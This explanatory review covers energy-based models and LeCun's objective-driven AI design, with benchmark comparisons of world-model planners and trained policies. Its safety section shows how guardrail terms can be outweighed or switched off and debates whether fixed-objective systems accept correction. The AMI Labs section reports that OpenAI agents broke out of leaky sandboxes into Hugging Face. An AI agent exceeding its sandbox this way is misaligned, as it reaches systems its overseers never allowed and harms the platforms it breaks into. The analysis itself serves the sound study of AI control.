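The EBT was worse on the kind of text it was trained on but better on three of the four unfamiliar sets. Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to overtake standard models at the size of leading systems, but leading systems were about a thousand times larger than the models they tested and trained on about a thousand times more data. EBTs also need more compute to train and run, and training often became unstable when the step size or number of steps was badly chosen.

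In an independent test, Zhao and Tang found much less benefit from using the energy as a check. They had a small EBT with 45 million parameters produce eight candidates for each token. Choosing the candidate with the lowest energy reduced perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, or 0.02 percent. Averaging the eight without using their energies reduced it by 0.09 percent. Zhao and Tang's method, which also uses stored records of how similar passages continued, reduced it by 1.74 percent. Gladstone and colleagues had reported gains of 10 to 14 percent from choosing among five candidates in their longest-trained models. Part of the gap may come from differences in scale and test text, since Gladstone's group found that extra computation helps most on unfamiliar data.

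Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEBFM*, trained a somewhat larger model, with 1.03 billion parameters, on up to 10 billion tokens of text. On one training corpus it averaged 44.7 percent across 19 question-answering tasks, against 39.8 percent for a GPT-style model of the same depth. The comparison matches the models on training text but not on computation, and the energy-based model needs more computation per token. It also relies on search much less than an EBT does. It takes a single gradient step on a hidden list of numbers, which an ordinary output layer then turns into token probabilities, so the energy never scores the token itself. In amortized optimization terms, the model is a learned predictor with one step of run-time refinement.

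Pu and colleagues could not easily train a larger model, because the standard software for splitting a model across processors doesn't efficiently support gradients of gradients. The whole model therefore had to fit in one processor's memory.

### Kona and the Sudoku results

Logical Intelligence sells an energy-based reasoning model called Kona 1.0. LeCun is the founding chair of the company's Technical Research Board, according to Payne (2026), in *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning*. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) outlines the design. Kona represents a whole chain of reasoning as lists of continuous numbers, and a learned energy function scores the chain, even when it is unfinished. Kona can then use gradients to repair the part that raises the energy, whereas a language model would usually have to regenerate everything after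 the mistake.

The company's published evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2 percent of hard puzzles, in 313 milliseconds on average. Leading language models from that period solved 2 percent overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9 percent. But the company had turned off the language models' ability to run code, which they could have used to write a Sudoku solver. Kona had also learned Sudoku for the demonstration, while the language models had no special training on it. Neither post gives Kona's size or any measured result outside Sudoku.

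Later work suggests that Sudoku is an easy test for this kind of system. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) solved 99.9 percent of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzle set by gradient descent on a learned energy. Their model has only 1.8 million parameters and uses the same energy to improve its answer, determine when to stop and choose among attempts. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Whittington (2026) reached 99.996 percent on that set with a learned version of an energy that Hopfield and David Tank devised in the 1980s. Training took 42 milliseconds on one graphics processor. Whittington considers energies very promising for learned reasoning, but calls Sudoku "trivially solvable" and warns against using it to judge whether a method will scale. Kona was tested on a different puzzle set, so its score isn't directly comparable,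 but a high Sudoku score is weak evidence that a system can handle chip design or power grids, which the company names as applications.

### Plausible answers and desirable answers

Logical Intelligence says that low energy means "more consistent with constraints / objectives". That phrase covers both whether an answer is plausible and whether anyone would want it, but the safety claim depends on the difference. An energy function learned from data usually measures only plausibility, meaning how well an answer fits its context, judging by the training examples. For example, one trained on recordings of ordinary traffic would give speeding a low energy if most of the recorded drivers were speeding.

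The energies in EBTs follow this pattern. Gladstone and colleagues found low energies for easily predicted words such as "the" and "but", and higher energies for words such as "research" and "problem". In a video, the energy was high while the scene was nearly empty and fell when a blue garment came into view, because the next frames were easier to predict.

Dai and Du separate the two kinds of score by writing the energy of a plan as a sum of four terms. Two terms measure plausibility and typically come from data. One is low when the predicted events are likely to follow from the actions, and the other is low when the actions resemble those in the training data. The remaining two terms measure desirability and come from whoever sets the task. They cover the costs and rewards along the way, and the goal.

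Because the model adds the energy terms together, it can still choose a plan that the designers have penalized if that plan is plausible enough. Suppose a hospital robot's training data show it using the main corridor nine times out of ten and the back corridor once. If the energy of each choice is the negative natural logarithm of its frequency, the main corridor has an energy of 0.11 and the back corridor 2.30. The designers then add a penalty of 1 to the main corridor because patients walk there. Its total rises to 1.11, which is still lower than 2.30, so a robot that minimizes energy keeps using it. The penalty has to exceed 2.20 before the robot changes its route, and the designers can't work out that figure from the penalty term alone.

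An energy can measure something closer to desirability if its training data contain judgments. For example, when people compare pairs of answers, training can lower the energy of the answer they prefer and raise the energy of the other. The energy is still a neural network's estimate of what those people would prefer.

A learned energy comes from training rather than being written by hand like (*y*² − *x*)², even when its structure is more explicit. An EBT uses the output of a standard transformer as its energy. *NRGPT* (2025) instead builds a language model around a prescribed energy formula, but training still sets the numbers in the formula. Whittington describes the weights of the Sudoku model as interpretable because they encode the rules of the puzzle. In that case, people already knew the rules and could check the weights against them.

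Where the rules are known, people can also write the energy themselves. Zhao and Tang did this for Sudoku and mazes, and used it to choose among 128 candidate solutions from a trained network. Choosing by energy always found a correct solution when the candidates included one. In mazes this gave 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent when the system chose the candidate the network was most confident in. Writing the rules still took some care, because checking each square of a maze separately would accept a path with a detached loop beside it. Zhao and Tang therefore added a penalty for paths that don't connect properly from start to finish.

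## What is LeCun's objective-driven design?

Objective-driven AI combines the two methods described so far. It plans as a model predictive controller does, but with a learned world model, and it treats its objective as an energy to minimize. People write part of that energy, and the system learns the rest in training. LeCun (2022) presents the design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He credits other researchers with almost all the individual ideas and claims only to have assembled them into a consistent whole.

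### Six modules

| Module | What it does | Where its contents come from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from sensor readings | Training |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts which states would follow from proposed actions | Training |
| Cost | Gives each present or predicted state a number, the energy | Fixed terms from the designers, plus a trained critic |
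| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions, improves them and sends the first action to the motors | A search algorithm, plus a policy trained on its results |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | A suggested type of network, with details left open |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task at hand | Unspecified |

LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, which means the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would alter its output. The actor can therefore improve its plans by gradient descent.

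The configurator determines what the rest of the system attends to. If a kitchen robot had to carry soup to a table, the configurator would make perception extract the positions of the table and any people, and ignore the pattern on the floor tiles. Meta AI's preview of the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), listed how to build and train the configurator among the parts still to be defined, along with the details of the critic and the memory.

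### Fixed costs and a trained critic

The energy of a state *s* is a weighted sum of two groups of terms:

*C*(*s*) = *u*<sub>1</sub>IC<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + … + *u*<sub>*k*</sub>IC<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) + *v*<sub>1</sub>TC<sub>1</sub>(*s*) + … + *v*<sub>*l*</sub>TC<sub>*l*</sub>(*s*).

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which designers build in and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun suggests counterparts of pain and hunger, such as terms that rise with excessive force, heat or a low battery. Other terms would act as drives. Energy could be low when a walking robot stands up, or when a curious robot meets something new. It would be high when a robot wields a dangerous tool.

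LeCun prefers specifying an objective to programming the behavior directly because designers need to describe only what the robot should achieve, and the search can find new ways to achieve it when conditions change. He also says a system can learn from an expert, either by copying the expert's actions or by inferring an objective that would explain them and making it part of the critic.

The critic consists of the TC terms, which predict future intrinsic cost. Suppose the robot goes into the garden with a fifth of its battery left, at an intrinsic cost of 0.1, and half an hour later it is stranded there at a cost of 5. The memory stores both states with their costs, and the critic is trained to predict the later cost from the earlier state. A prediction of 1 would give a squared error of 16. Once the critic predicts well, the planner can avoid the garden without simulating the whole half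 hour. The critic therefore serves the same purpose as the terminal cost in model predictive control. The configurator can also use critic terms to set a subgoal, such as reaching the table.

LeCun says the intrinsic cost (IC) must be immutable, closed both to learning and to "external modifications", to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behavior. This protects the cost from tampering, but it also stops people from correcting it in a system already in use. The protection covers only the IC terms. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v* and can change them between tasks. If it sets a term's weight to zero, the term stays intact but has no effect. A designer who wants a guardrail to hold for every task would have to fix its weight as well.

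Fixed terms also depend on trained parts for their input, because the state *s* is a list of numbers that the perception module has learned to produce. A battery term can use a gauge reading, but LeCun's proposed empathy term, which lowers the energy when people nearby are joyful, requires a way to detect joy. Nobody can write a formula for that by hand, so designers would presumably train a detector and freeze it before release.

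### Mode 2: planning

LeCun calls deliberate planning Mode 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2". In the soup example, suppose that the critic term is the number of steps left to the table, with a weight of 1. An intrinsic term equals 1 whenever the hot soup is within a metre of a person, with a weight of 20. A child is standing just over a metre from the direct path. The robot would then go through seven steps:

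1. Perception estimates the positions of the robot, the child and the table.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of four actions along the direct path.
3. The world model predicts the resulting states, which are 2, 1, 0 and 0 steps from the table.
4. The cost module adds up the energy of these states, which comes to 3.
5. The actor looks for a cheaper sequence, repeating steps 2 to 4. A detour would leave the robot 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps away, for a total of 6, so the direct path remains the best.
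6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The robot then observes the result and plans again.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

LeCun describes his objective-driven design as model predictive control in which the model and the cost function are learned. This matters for the safety claim because an engineer who reads only the fixed terms of the cost function misses the learned terms, which the search also minimizes.

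The child may also move. LeCun's world model represents what it cannot predict with a latent variable, an extra input that takes different values for different possible futures. One value could mean that the child stays put and another that the child steps towards the robot. If the child steps forward, the direct path has a cost of 23. According to LeCun's 2024 slides, the system can plan for the average case or for the worst. If the child steps forward one time in ten, the direct path has an average cost of 5, and an average-case planner takes it. A worst-case planner compares 23 with the detour's 6 and takes the detour. With a weight of 40 on the safety term, the direct path's average cost rises to 7 and both planners take the detour, although the written rule about hot soup is the same in all these cases.

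### Mode 1: acting from habit

Planning is slow, and the design has only one world model, so the system can plan for only one complex task at a time. For familiar tasks it can use Mode 1, in which a policy module turns the estimated state directly into an action.

After the system solves a problem by planning in Mode 2, it trains the policy to choose an action in each state that is closer to the planner's. LeCun calls this amortized inference. Several policies can run at once, each for its own set of tasks. A policy can also supply the first guess for a Mode 2 search, so that the search needs less computation.

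In Mode 1, the system uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose its action. The cost module still computes the energy of the present state, but the system only records it. A robot that has practised carrying soup would keep its distance from children only to the extent that its policy had learned to imitate plans that did so. The guardrails shaped the policy during training, as an objective shapes any trained policy, but the system doesn't check the action against them before the robot moves. LeCun's claim that the system is safe by construction can therefore apply only to Mode 2, unless designers add such a check to Mode 1.

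### Predicting summaries with a JEPA

A planner needs a world model, and LeCun regards designing and training world models as arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. One option is a generative model that predicts future video pixel by pixel, but this fails because nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible frames, and because most of the detail in a future frame can't be deduced from earlier ones, as LeCun and Manyika discuss in their conversation. The analogous method works for text because a model can assign a probability to every possible next token.

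Scientists deal with the same difficulty by leaving out details. With the ideal gas law, they can predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. In Meta AI's example, a driver anticipates what nearby cars will do but not the position of each leaf on the trees by the road.

LeCun proposes learning such summaries with a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Encoders turn two related inputs, such as a video clip *x* and the clip *y* that follows it, into lists of numbers, *s*<sub>*x*</sub> and *s*<sub>*y*</sub>. A predictor then predicts *s*<sub>*y*</sub> from *s*<sub>*x*</sub>. In a world model, the predictor also receives the action. The robot planners that compare a predicted list of numbers with the list for a goal picture work the same way.

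A JEPA's encoder can drop an unpredictable detail from the summary if the detail doesn't matter. If it does matter, a latent variable can stand for the missing information. When a car approaches a fork in the road, for example, the variable could have one value for left and another for right, and the model would predict a different summary for each.

As in other energy-based models, the training has to prevent collapse, which here would mean that the encoders give every clip the same list of numbers. Meta AI gives four criteria for training:

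- *s*<sub>*x*</sub> should hold as much information as possible about *x*.
- *s*<sub>*y*</sub> should hold as much information as possible about *y*.
- The predictor should be able to work out *s*<sub>*y*</sub> from *s*<sub>*x*</sub>.
- The latent variable should carry as little information as possible.

Without the last one, the latent variable could simply contain the answer, and the predictor would have no need to learn anything from *x*.

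A method called VICReg turns the first three into quantities that a computer can minimize. It requires each number in the summary to vary across clips by at least a set amount, which rules out a constant output. An encoder could still meet this requirement by repeating one varying number many times, so VICReg also makes the numbers as independent of each other as possible. A third term penalizes prediction errors.

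These criteria reward the encoder for keeping information in general and for dropping whatever is hard to predict, which could include the sudden movements of a small child. None of them refers to safety. A guardrail term can penalize only what the summary contains, so designers would need to check that the encoder has kept the facts their guardrails depend on.

### Planning at several levels

Rough predictions can stay accurate further ahead than detailed ones. In Meta AI's example, anyone can predict that a cook making crêpes will mix the batter, fry it and flip the crêpe, but can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead. LeCun therefore stacks JEPAs so that each higher level uses a coarser summary to predict further ahead.

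LeCun illustrates this in his slides with a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimizes the distance to Paris and plans to reach an airport and take a plane. Information about the traffic isn't available yet. Being at the airport then becomes the objective of the level below, which minimizes the distance to the airport by planning to go down to the street and take a taxi. Further levels would continue down to the control of individual muscles.

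The upper level's "actions" are conditions that the lower level has to meet. In Meta AI's account of a two-level system, the upper actor optimizes its plan for several possible values of the latent variable and passes the resulting subgoals to the lower actor. The lower actor optimizes its plan in the same way with its own model, and only the first action of that plan is sent to the motors.

People write the top-level goal, and the system generates the subgoals. Someone who reads "distance to Paris" can't tell that the system will next try to minimize the distance to a taxi. The slides place guardrail terms at every level, so that they would apply to subgoals as well. But each level has its own learned representation of the world. A rule about collisions can be applied at a level where the model predicts positions, but not at one where the only states are cities and airports.

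### The safety case

In 2022 LeCun mainly wanted to build machines that learn as efficiently as animals, and he mentioned the fixed intrinsic cost mostly as the source of the system's drives. By 2024 he also presented the architecture as an answer to the dangers of language models.

In his slides from that year, he calculates that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent. He concludes that language models are not controllable and that only a major redesign could fix them.

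The formula holds only if errors are equally likely at every token and nothing later in the answer can repair them. A model that checks and revises its work breaks the second assumption. LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI can now prove mathematical theorems, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news article from 金融界. Long proofs would be nearly impossible if errors accumulated as the formula predicts.

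LeCun has a better argument about fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make a model behave well. In the conversation with Manyika, he points out that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but people can ask infinitely many others, which the model may answer badly. An objective-driven system would instead evaluate each new plan against the same guardrails, even in situations nobody anticipated. This is an advantage if the guardrail terms give sensible scores in those situations. But a term that relies on a trained detector could have the same trouble with unfamiliar cases that LeCun finds in language models.

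LeCun made his strongest statement of the safety case in 2026, in the post where he called for guardrails "by construction". According to LeCun, Yoshua Bengio had proposed at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, like an idealized scientist, because goals could give them dangerous drives. In the post, as quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, LeCun agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason, which is that they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans who produced the text".

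LeCun's main objection to Bengio is that no system can do anything useful without an objective. Yet he says in the same post that language models have none, and he recommends them in his 2024 slides for writing and coding help. A system trained to predict accurately needs an objective during training, but it can be useful afterwards without searching for outputs that achieve a goal. So the objection doesn't rule out Bengio's proposal. It applies more strongly to robots and other systems that must act, because they need some way to choose between actions.

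The post also describes a stronger guarantee than earlier descriptions of the design: the system "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints", which makes them hard constraints. In the 2022 paper, the design adds weighted costs together, and in the 2024 slides, the system looks for actions that minimize the objectives. If the costs are finite, each guardrail is a soft constraint, so designers would have to change the design to guarantee that the system obeys the guardrails.

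Two of the guardrails, empathy and submission to humans, concern people. Empathy already appears in the 2022 paper, in which a robot would find human pain unpleasant, as social animals do. A robot that minimized this cost would have a reason to relieve pain, but also to avoid seeing it, unless the cost included the pain of people out of its sight. Submission would need a cost term that is low when the system obeys, and designers would have to decide whom it should obey when two people disagree. The 2022 list of drives includes pleasure in human praise but no term for obedience. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun expects the relationship to resemble that of a scientist with a staff of research assistants, in which "we will still be their boss" even if the systems are better at solving problems. In the earlier *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun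 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed about whether a system with fixed objectives would accept correction from people.

LeCun doesn't expect the first guardrails to be perfect, but he said in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system able to dominate humanity will suddenly appear. If he is right about the pace, engineers can find faults while systems are still weak and correct them in the next version. The argument is much weaker for a fault that appears only in a very capable system, or one that spreads to many copies before anyone notices it.

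### AMI Labs and the 2026 incidents

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, where he had led AI research for 12 years. His new company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, LeCun's term for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans. The Paris-based company is building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

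AMI Labs' aims follow from LeCun's criticism of today's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In a talk at Brown University (2026), he called current AI "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". According to the university's account, such systems have no concept of how their actions might affect the world. An agent that can't predict the results of an action can't check them against a guardrail, so the argument that the design is safe depends on AMI Labs or someone else building a good enough world model.

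In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul, he said again that the incidents had mainly exposed weak safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk.

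A better sandbox would have reduced the harm regardless of the agents' goals, because it limits what any system can reach, whether that system is a badly designed planner or a language model. LeCun's diagnosis therefore offers little support for the objective-driven design in particular. If the agents did only what people had asked, the break-in also shows that a system can carry out its instructions and still do harm. An objective-driven agent with the same task would have stayed inside only if a designer had thought to penalize leaving and the agent's world model had represented the break-in as a way of leaving.

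## How well do planners with learned models perform against trained policies?

According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a reusable world model lets an agent plan in new situations and switch tasks without retraining. Researchers have compared such planners with trained policies on robot arms and in simulations. In the main tests, the planner minimizes the distance between a predicted state and a picture of the goal, and its objective has no guardrail terms. The tests therefore measure how capable these planners are, but not whether guardrails would hold.

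### Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories

The most prominent test used V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of the arm's movements. They tested the system on arms of the same type in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, without training it there or giving it a reward.

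The researchers gave the system a photograph of the desired result for each task. The planner searches only one step ahead. It runs ten rounds of the cross-entropy method, with 800 candidate movements in each, and plans again after every executed movement. The search is limited to movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unusual in the training data.

Assran and colleagues compared this planner with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings before the researchers trained it further on the collection from which V-JEPA 2-AC's robot videos came. Each system made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The table gives average success rates in percent:

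| Task | Octo (policy) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10 | 65 |

The box-moving results differ by one success in 20 attempts, but the differences with the cup are too large to explain by chance. But the two systems differ in much more than planning. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder was trained on a million hours of video that Octo was not trained on, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the search.

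The researchers also did part of the planning in the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner worked toward the first photograph for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four, so it didn't have to find the plan of grasping the object before moving it. Assran and colleagues say that planning without these photographs would require a longer horizon, which makes predictions less accurate and the number of possible plans exponentially larger. In LeCun's full design, the upper levels would generate such subgoals.

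Each action took 16 seconds to compute on one graphics processor, so 18 actions required almost five minutes of planning. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, and it never completed a pick-and-place task. This result supports LeCun's case for predicting summaries instead of pixels, at least for planning.

V-JEPA 2-AC was sensitive to the position of the camera. If the robot's base is out of view, the model has to infer which way a command will move the arm in the image. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well in all their experiments. In one reaching task, the action with the lowest energy pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as the correct one. Replanning can correct an error like this by moving the arm again, and the arm came within 4 centimetres of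 the goal in all three reaching tests.

### Why good predictions are not enough

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the parts of planners with learned models one at a time. They found that even when a model accurately predicts the results of a long series of actions, planning with it can still fail.

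One reason is that the best search method depends on the task. In simulated arm tasks where the robot can head straight for the goal, gradient-based search did at least as well as the cross-entropy method. It did very badly in mazes, where the path to the goal may first lead away from it, because the search got stuck in a local minimum. The cross-entropy method was the best choice overall.

Another reason is that the planner feeds each prediction back into the model to make the next one, so errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. Terver and colleagues reduced these errors by also training the model on its own predictions. Two steps of this training worked best in simulation, and six worked best on recordings of real robots. More steps make the model more stable over a long plan but less accurate at each step.

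The distance to the goal can also be too coarse a guide. A simulated arm without readings of its joint positions came close to the target and then swung back and forth, because small movements near the goal hardly changed the summary of the camera image.

With the best combination of parts, the planner succeeded in 84 percent of attempts in a simple maze and 70 percent on Push-T, where the system pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. A model trained on real-robot video did much worse when it controlled a simulated arm without further training, succeeding in 25 percent of reaching tasks and 31 percent of placing tasks. A retrained V-JEPA 2-AC scored 16 and 33 percent on the same tasks. These rates are far below those from the two laboratories, though the simulator's images look less like the training data.

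*LeWorldModel* presents a model with 15 million parameters that trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It produces a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier planner built on a large pretrained image encoder. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and on moving a two-jointed arm, slightly worse on moving a cube, and worse on Two-Room, where a dot only has to pass through a door. The goals were close by, each taken from the same recording as the starting state, 25 time steps later. In most of the tasks, the planner had 50 time steps to reach the goal.

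LeWorldModel planned worse than a rival model, PLDM, on Two-Room, the simplest task in the set. Its summaries recorded the dot's position as accurately as PLDM's did, so the fault probably lay in its predictions or in the search.

In other cases the model gets the physics wrong or leaves it out. In one Push-T example from *PhysiCalWorld* (2026), a push moved and turned the block much further than LeWorldModel predicted. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but still omit physical facts that the planner needs. Training the model to keep such facts helps. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tied the summaries to the robot's physical position and motion, and reached 100 percent on Two-Room, 98 percent on Push-T and 87 percent on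 the cube task.

These gains are on small benchmarks. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described two preprints from LeCun's research circle in late May 2026, one giving a formal proof in support of JEPA and the other finding that current world models are still brittle. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes an attempt to scale up by training the predictor on data from many kinds of robot while keeping the same planning method.

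### When replanning makes a planner worse

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found that frequent replanning, which normally helps a controller, lowered the success rate of a cross-entropy planner using LeWorldModel on Push-T. The planner succeeded in 90 percent of attempts when it carried out five blocks of actions before replanning, but in 34 percent when it replanned after every block.

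A likely explanation is that LeWorldModel's planner scores only the last state of each plan. Suppose the state is 1, the target is 0, each action can change the state by up to 1, and the plan has five steps. Moving to the target immediately and staying there gets a perfect score, but so does waiting for four steps and moving on the fifth. A controller that replans after every step can therefore choose to wait each time and never reach the target. Bansal and colleagues observed this behavior in learned controllers trained with a similar objective and called it "horizon-reset procrastination".

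In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang fixed the planner's failures on Push-T and Two-Room by scoring the state at which the controller would next replan. On other tasks, adding a cost for every step of the plan, like the stage costs in ordinary model predictive control, helped substantially. The planner had been failing with an objective that anyone could read, and the researchers fixed it without retraining the model. The fix supports the claim that people can edit such systems, but the original failure shows how easily they can misjudge what a simple objective will produce.

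### The same world model with and without search

A fair test of planning would keep the world model and training data fixed and change only how the system chooses its actions. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 18 frozen world models. Each model plans on two or three levels, in the way LeCun proposed.

Their starting point was a planner that begins with random actions and improves them by gradient descent, in up to 90 steps per level. They then trained a network to propose whole plans, using recordings labelled with the states that the actions had actually reached. In one version, the system simply carries out a single proposal, as a trained policy would, although the model still turns the upper levels' proposals into subgoals. In another version, the network makes many proposals and the world model picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. A last version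 adjusts each proposal in five gradient steps before choosing. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Task (levels) | Gradient search | Single proposal | Best of many proposals | Best after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (2) | 49.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.0 |
| Cube (3) | 48.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T (2) | 43.3 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Push-T (3) | 9.3 | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.7 |
| FourRoom (3) | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
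| AntMaze (3) | 67.6 | 44.7 | 78.7 | 89.1 |

The single proposal beat the gradient search in four of the six settings. It lost on two-level Push-T and on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. On the cube and FourRoom tasks, the recordings evidently contained enough good behavior for the network to succeed without comparing plans. Choosing among many proposals did at least as well as either method in every setting.

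It also took much less computation than search. On AntMaze, the gradient search needed 131 trillion calculations per attempt, compared with 1.62 trillion for choosing among many proposals and 0.25 trillion for a single proposal. Much of the extra search was wasted because, after a few steps, it mostly found plans that scored better under the model but didn't work better.

The gradient search was also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues ran it three times on the same 50 tasks with one AntMaze world model, changing only the random actions from which the search began. Each run solved 68 to 80 percent of the tasks, and 92 percent of the tasks were solved in at least one run. On almost half the tasks, some runs succeeded and others failed.

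Bansal and colleagues also replaced search with a trained network, but theirs revises one plan several times. The world model predicts the outcome of each version, and the network uses that prediction to correct the plan. This takes 20 prediction steps per plan, compared with 45,000 for the cross-entropy method. When it replanned after every block, the controller succeeded in 94 percent of Push-T attempts. Across four tasks, it was 3 to 49 times faster than the matched search and more successful in each comparison.

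Planning can also improve an existing policy. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a model that proposes actions and predicts their results. Searching over its proposals improved average performance without retraining, but the search was slow and needed a stated goal. The evidence from these simulations favors using a model to evaluate a learned policy's proposals rather than searching from random actions.

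### Robots without an explicit planner

Most leading robot systems use trained policies. Terver and colleagues credit the best results in manipulation to vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

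These figures aren't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's. Packing car parts is a specific industrial job, while V-JEPA 2-AC controlled a different robot in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and its goals were given as photographs instead of written instructions. The language models were tested in simulation. But these systems show that a robot can do useful work without the kind of explicit planner LeCun advocates, which makes his remark that current AI is "completely helpless" in the physical world hard to defend.

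### Drone racing and Go

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song et al., 2023) compared optimal control with reinforcement learning on a racing drone. The optimal-control approach plans a trajectory through the gates, then uses a controller to follow it. The reinforcement-learning policy learned in simulation, with rewards for progress along the course. It flew better than the optimal controllers and reached 108 kilometres per hour.

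Song and colleagues attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to a better objective rather than better optimization. The drone had to finish quickly, but the controller's objective was to stay close to a planned line. When the air or the motors behaved differently from the model, returning to that line was not always the fastest response. The policy had no line to follow. Its training also varied the simulated physics, so it learned responses that worked under many conditions.

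In Go, search gave a very large advantage. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested AlphaGo Zero with and without its tree search. Its Elo rating was about 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the same neural network chose moves without it. Under the Elo formula, a difference of 2,130 points means that the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

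Without search, the network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. It had learned to predict the moves that its own search selected, but on its own it was still far weaker than the planner.

Go is an ideal case for planning, because the rules are an exact model and winning is exactly what the designers want. For the racing drone, both the model and the objective were approximations. The same is largely true of robots that plan with a learned model towards a goal picture, and better search alone can't correct either approximation.

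### Turning planners into policies

The computation needed to search at every decision gives designers a strong reason to replace the planner with a policy once they have used it to find good behavior. Dai and Du see fine-tuning as the same kind of trade.

Control engineers can do this exactly for some small problems, as with the limited −0.6*x* in the earlier example, and they call it *explicit* model predictive control. Any proof about the planner still holds for the stored rule, but the rule can be very large. Each action in a plan may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so a plan of 20 actions has up to 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Each combination may need a separate formula.

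For larger problems, designers can train a network to imitate the planner. LeCun's Mode 1 works this way. According to *World Models and Planning*, a wiki on JEPA research, no JEPA system has yet trained such a policy on its own plans. Bansal and colleagues' controller comes close, but it learns from predicted distances to the goal rather than finished plans.

Some driving systems have dropped hand-written planning code altogether. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software describe a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Such a network learns from recorded driving, so its training may never have involved a planner whose objective it could learn.

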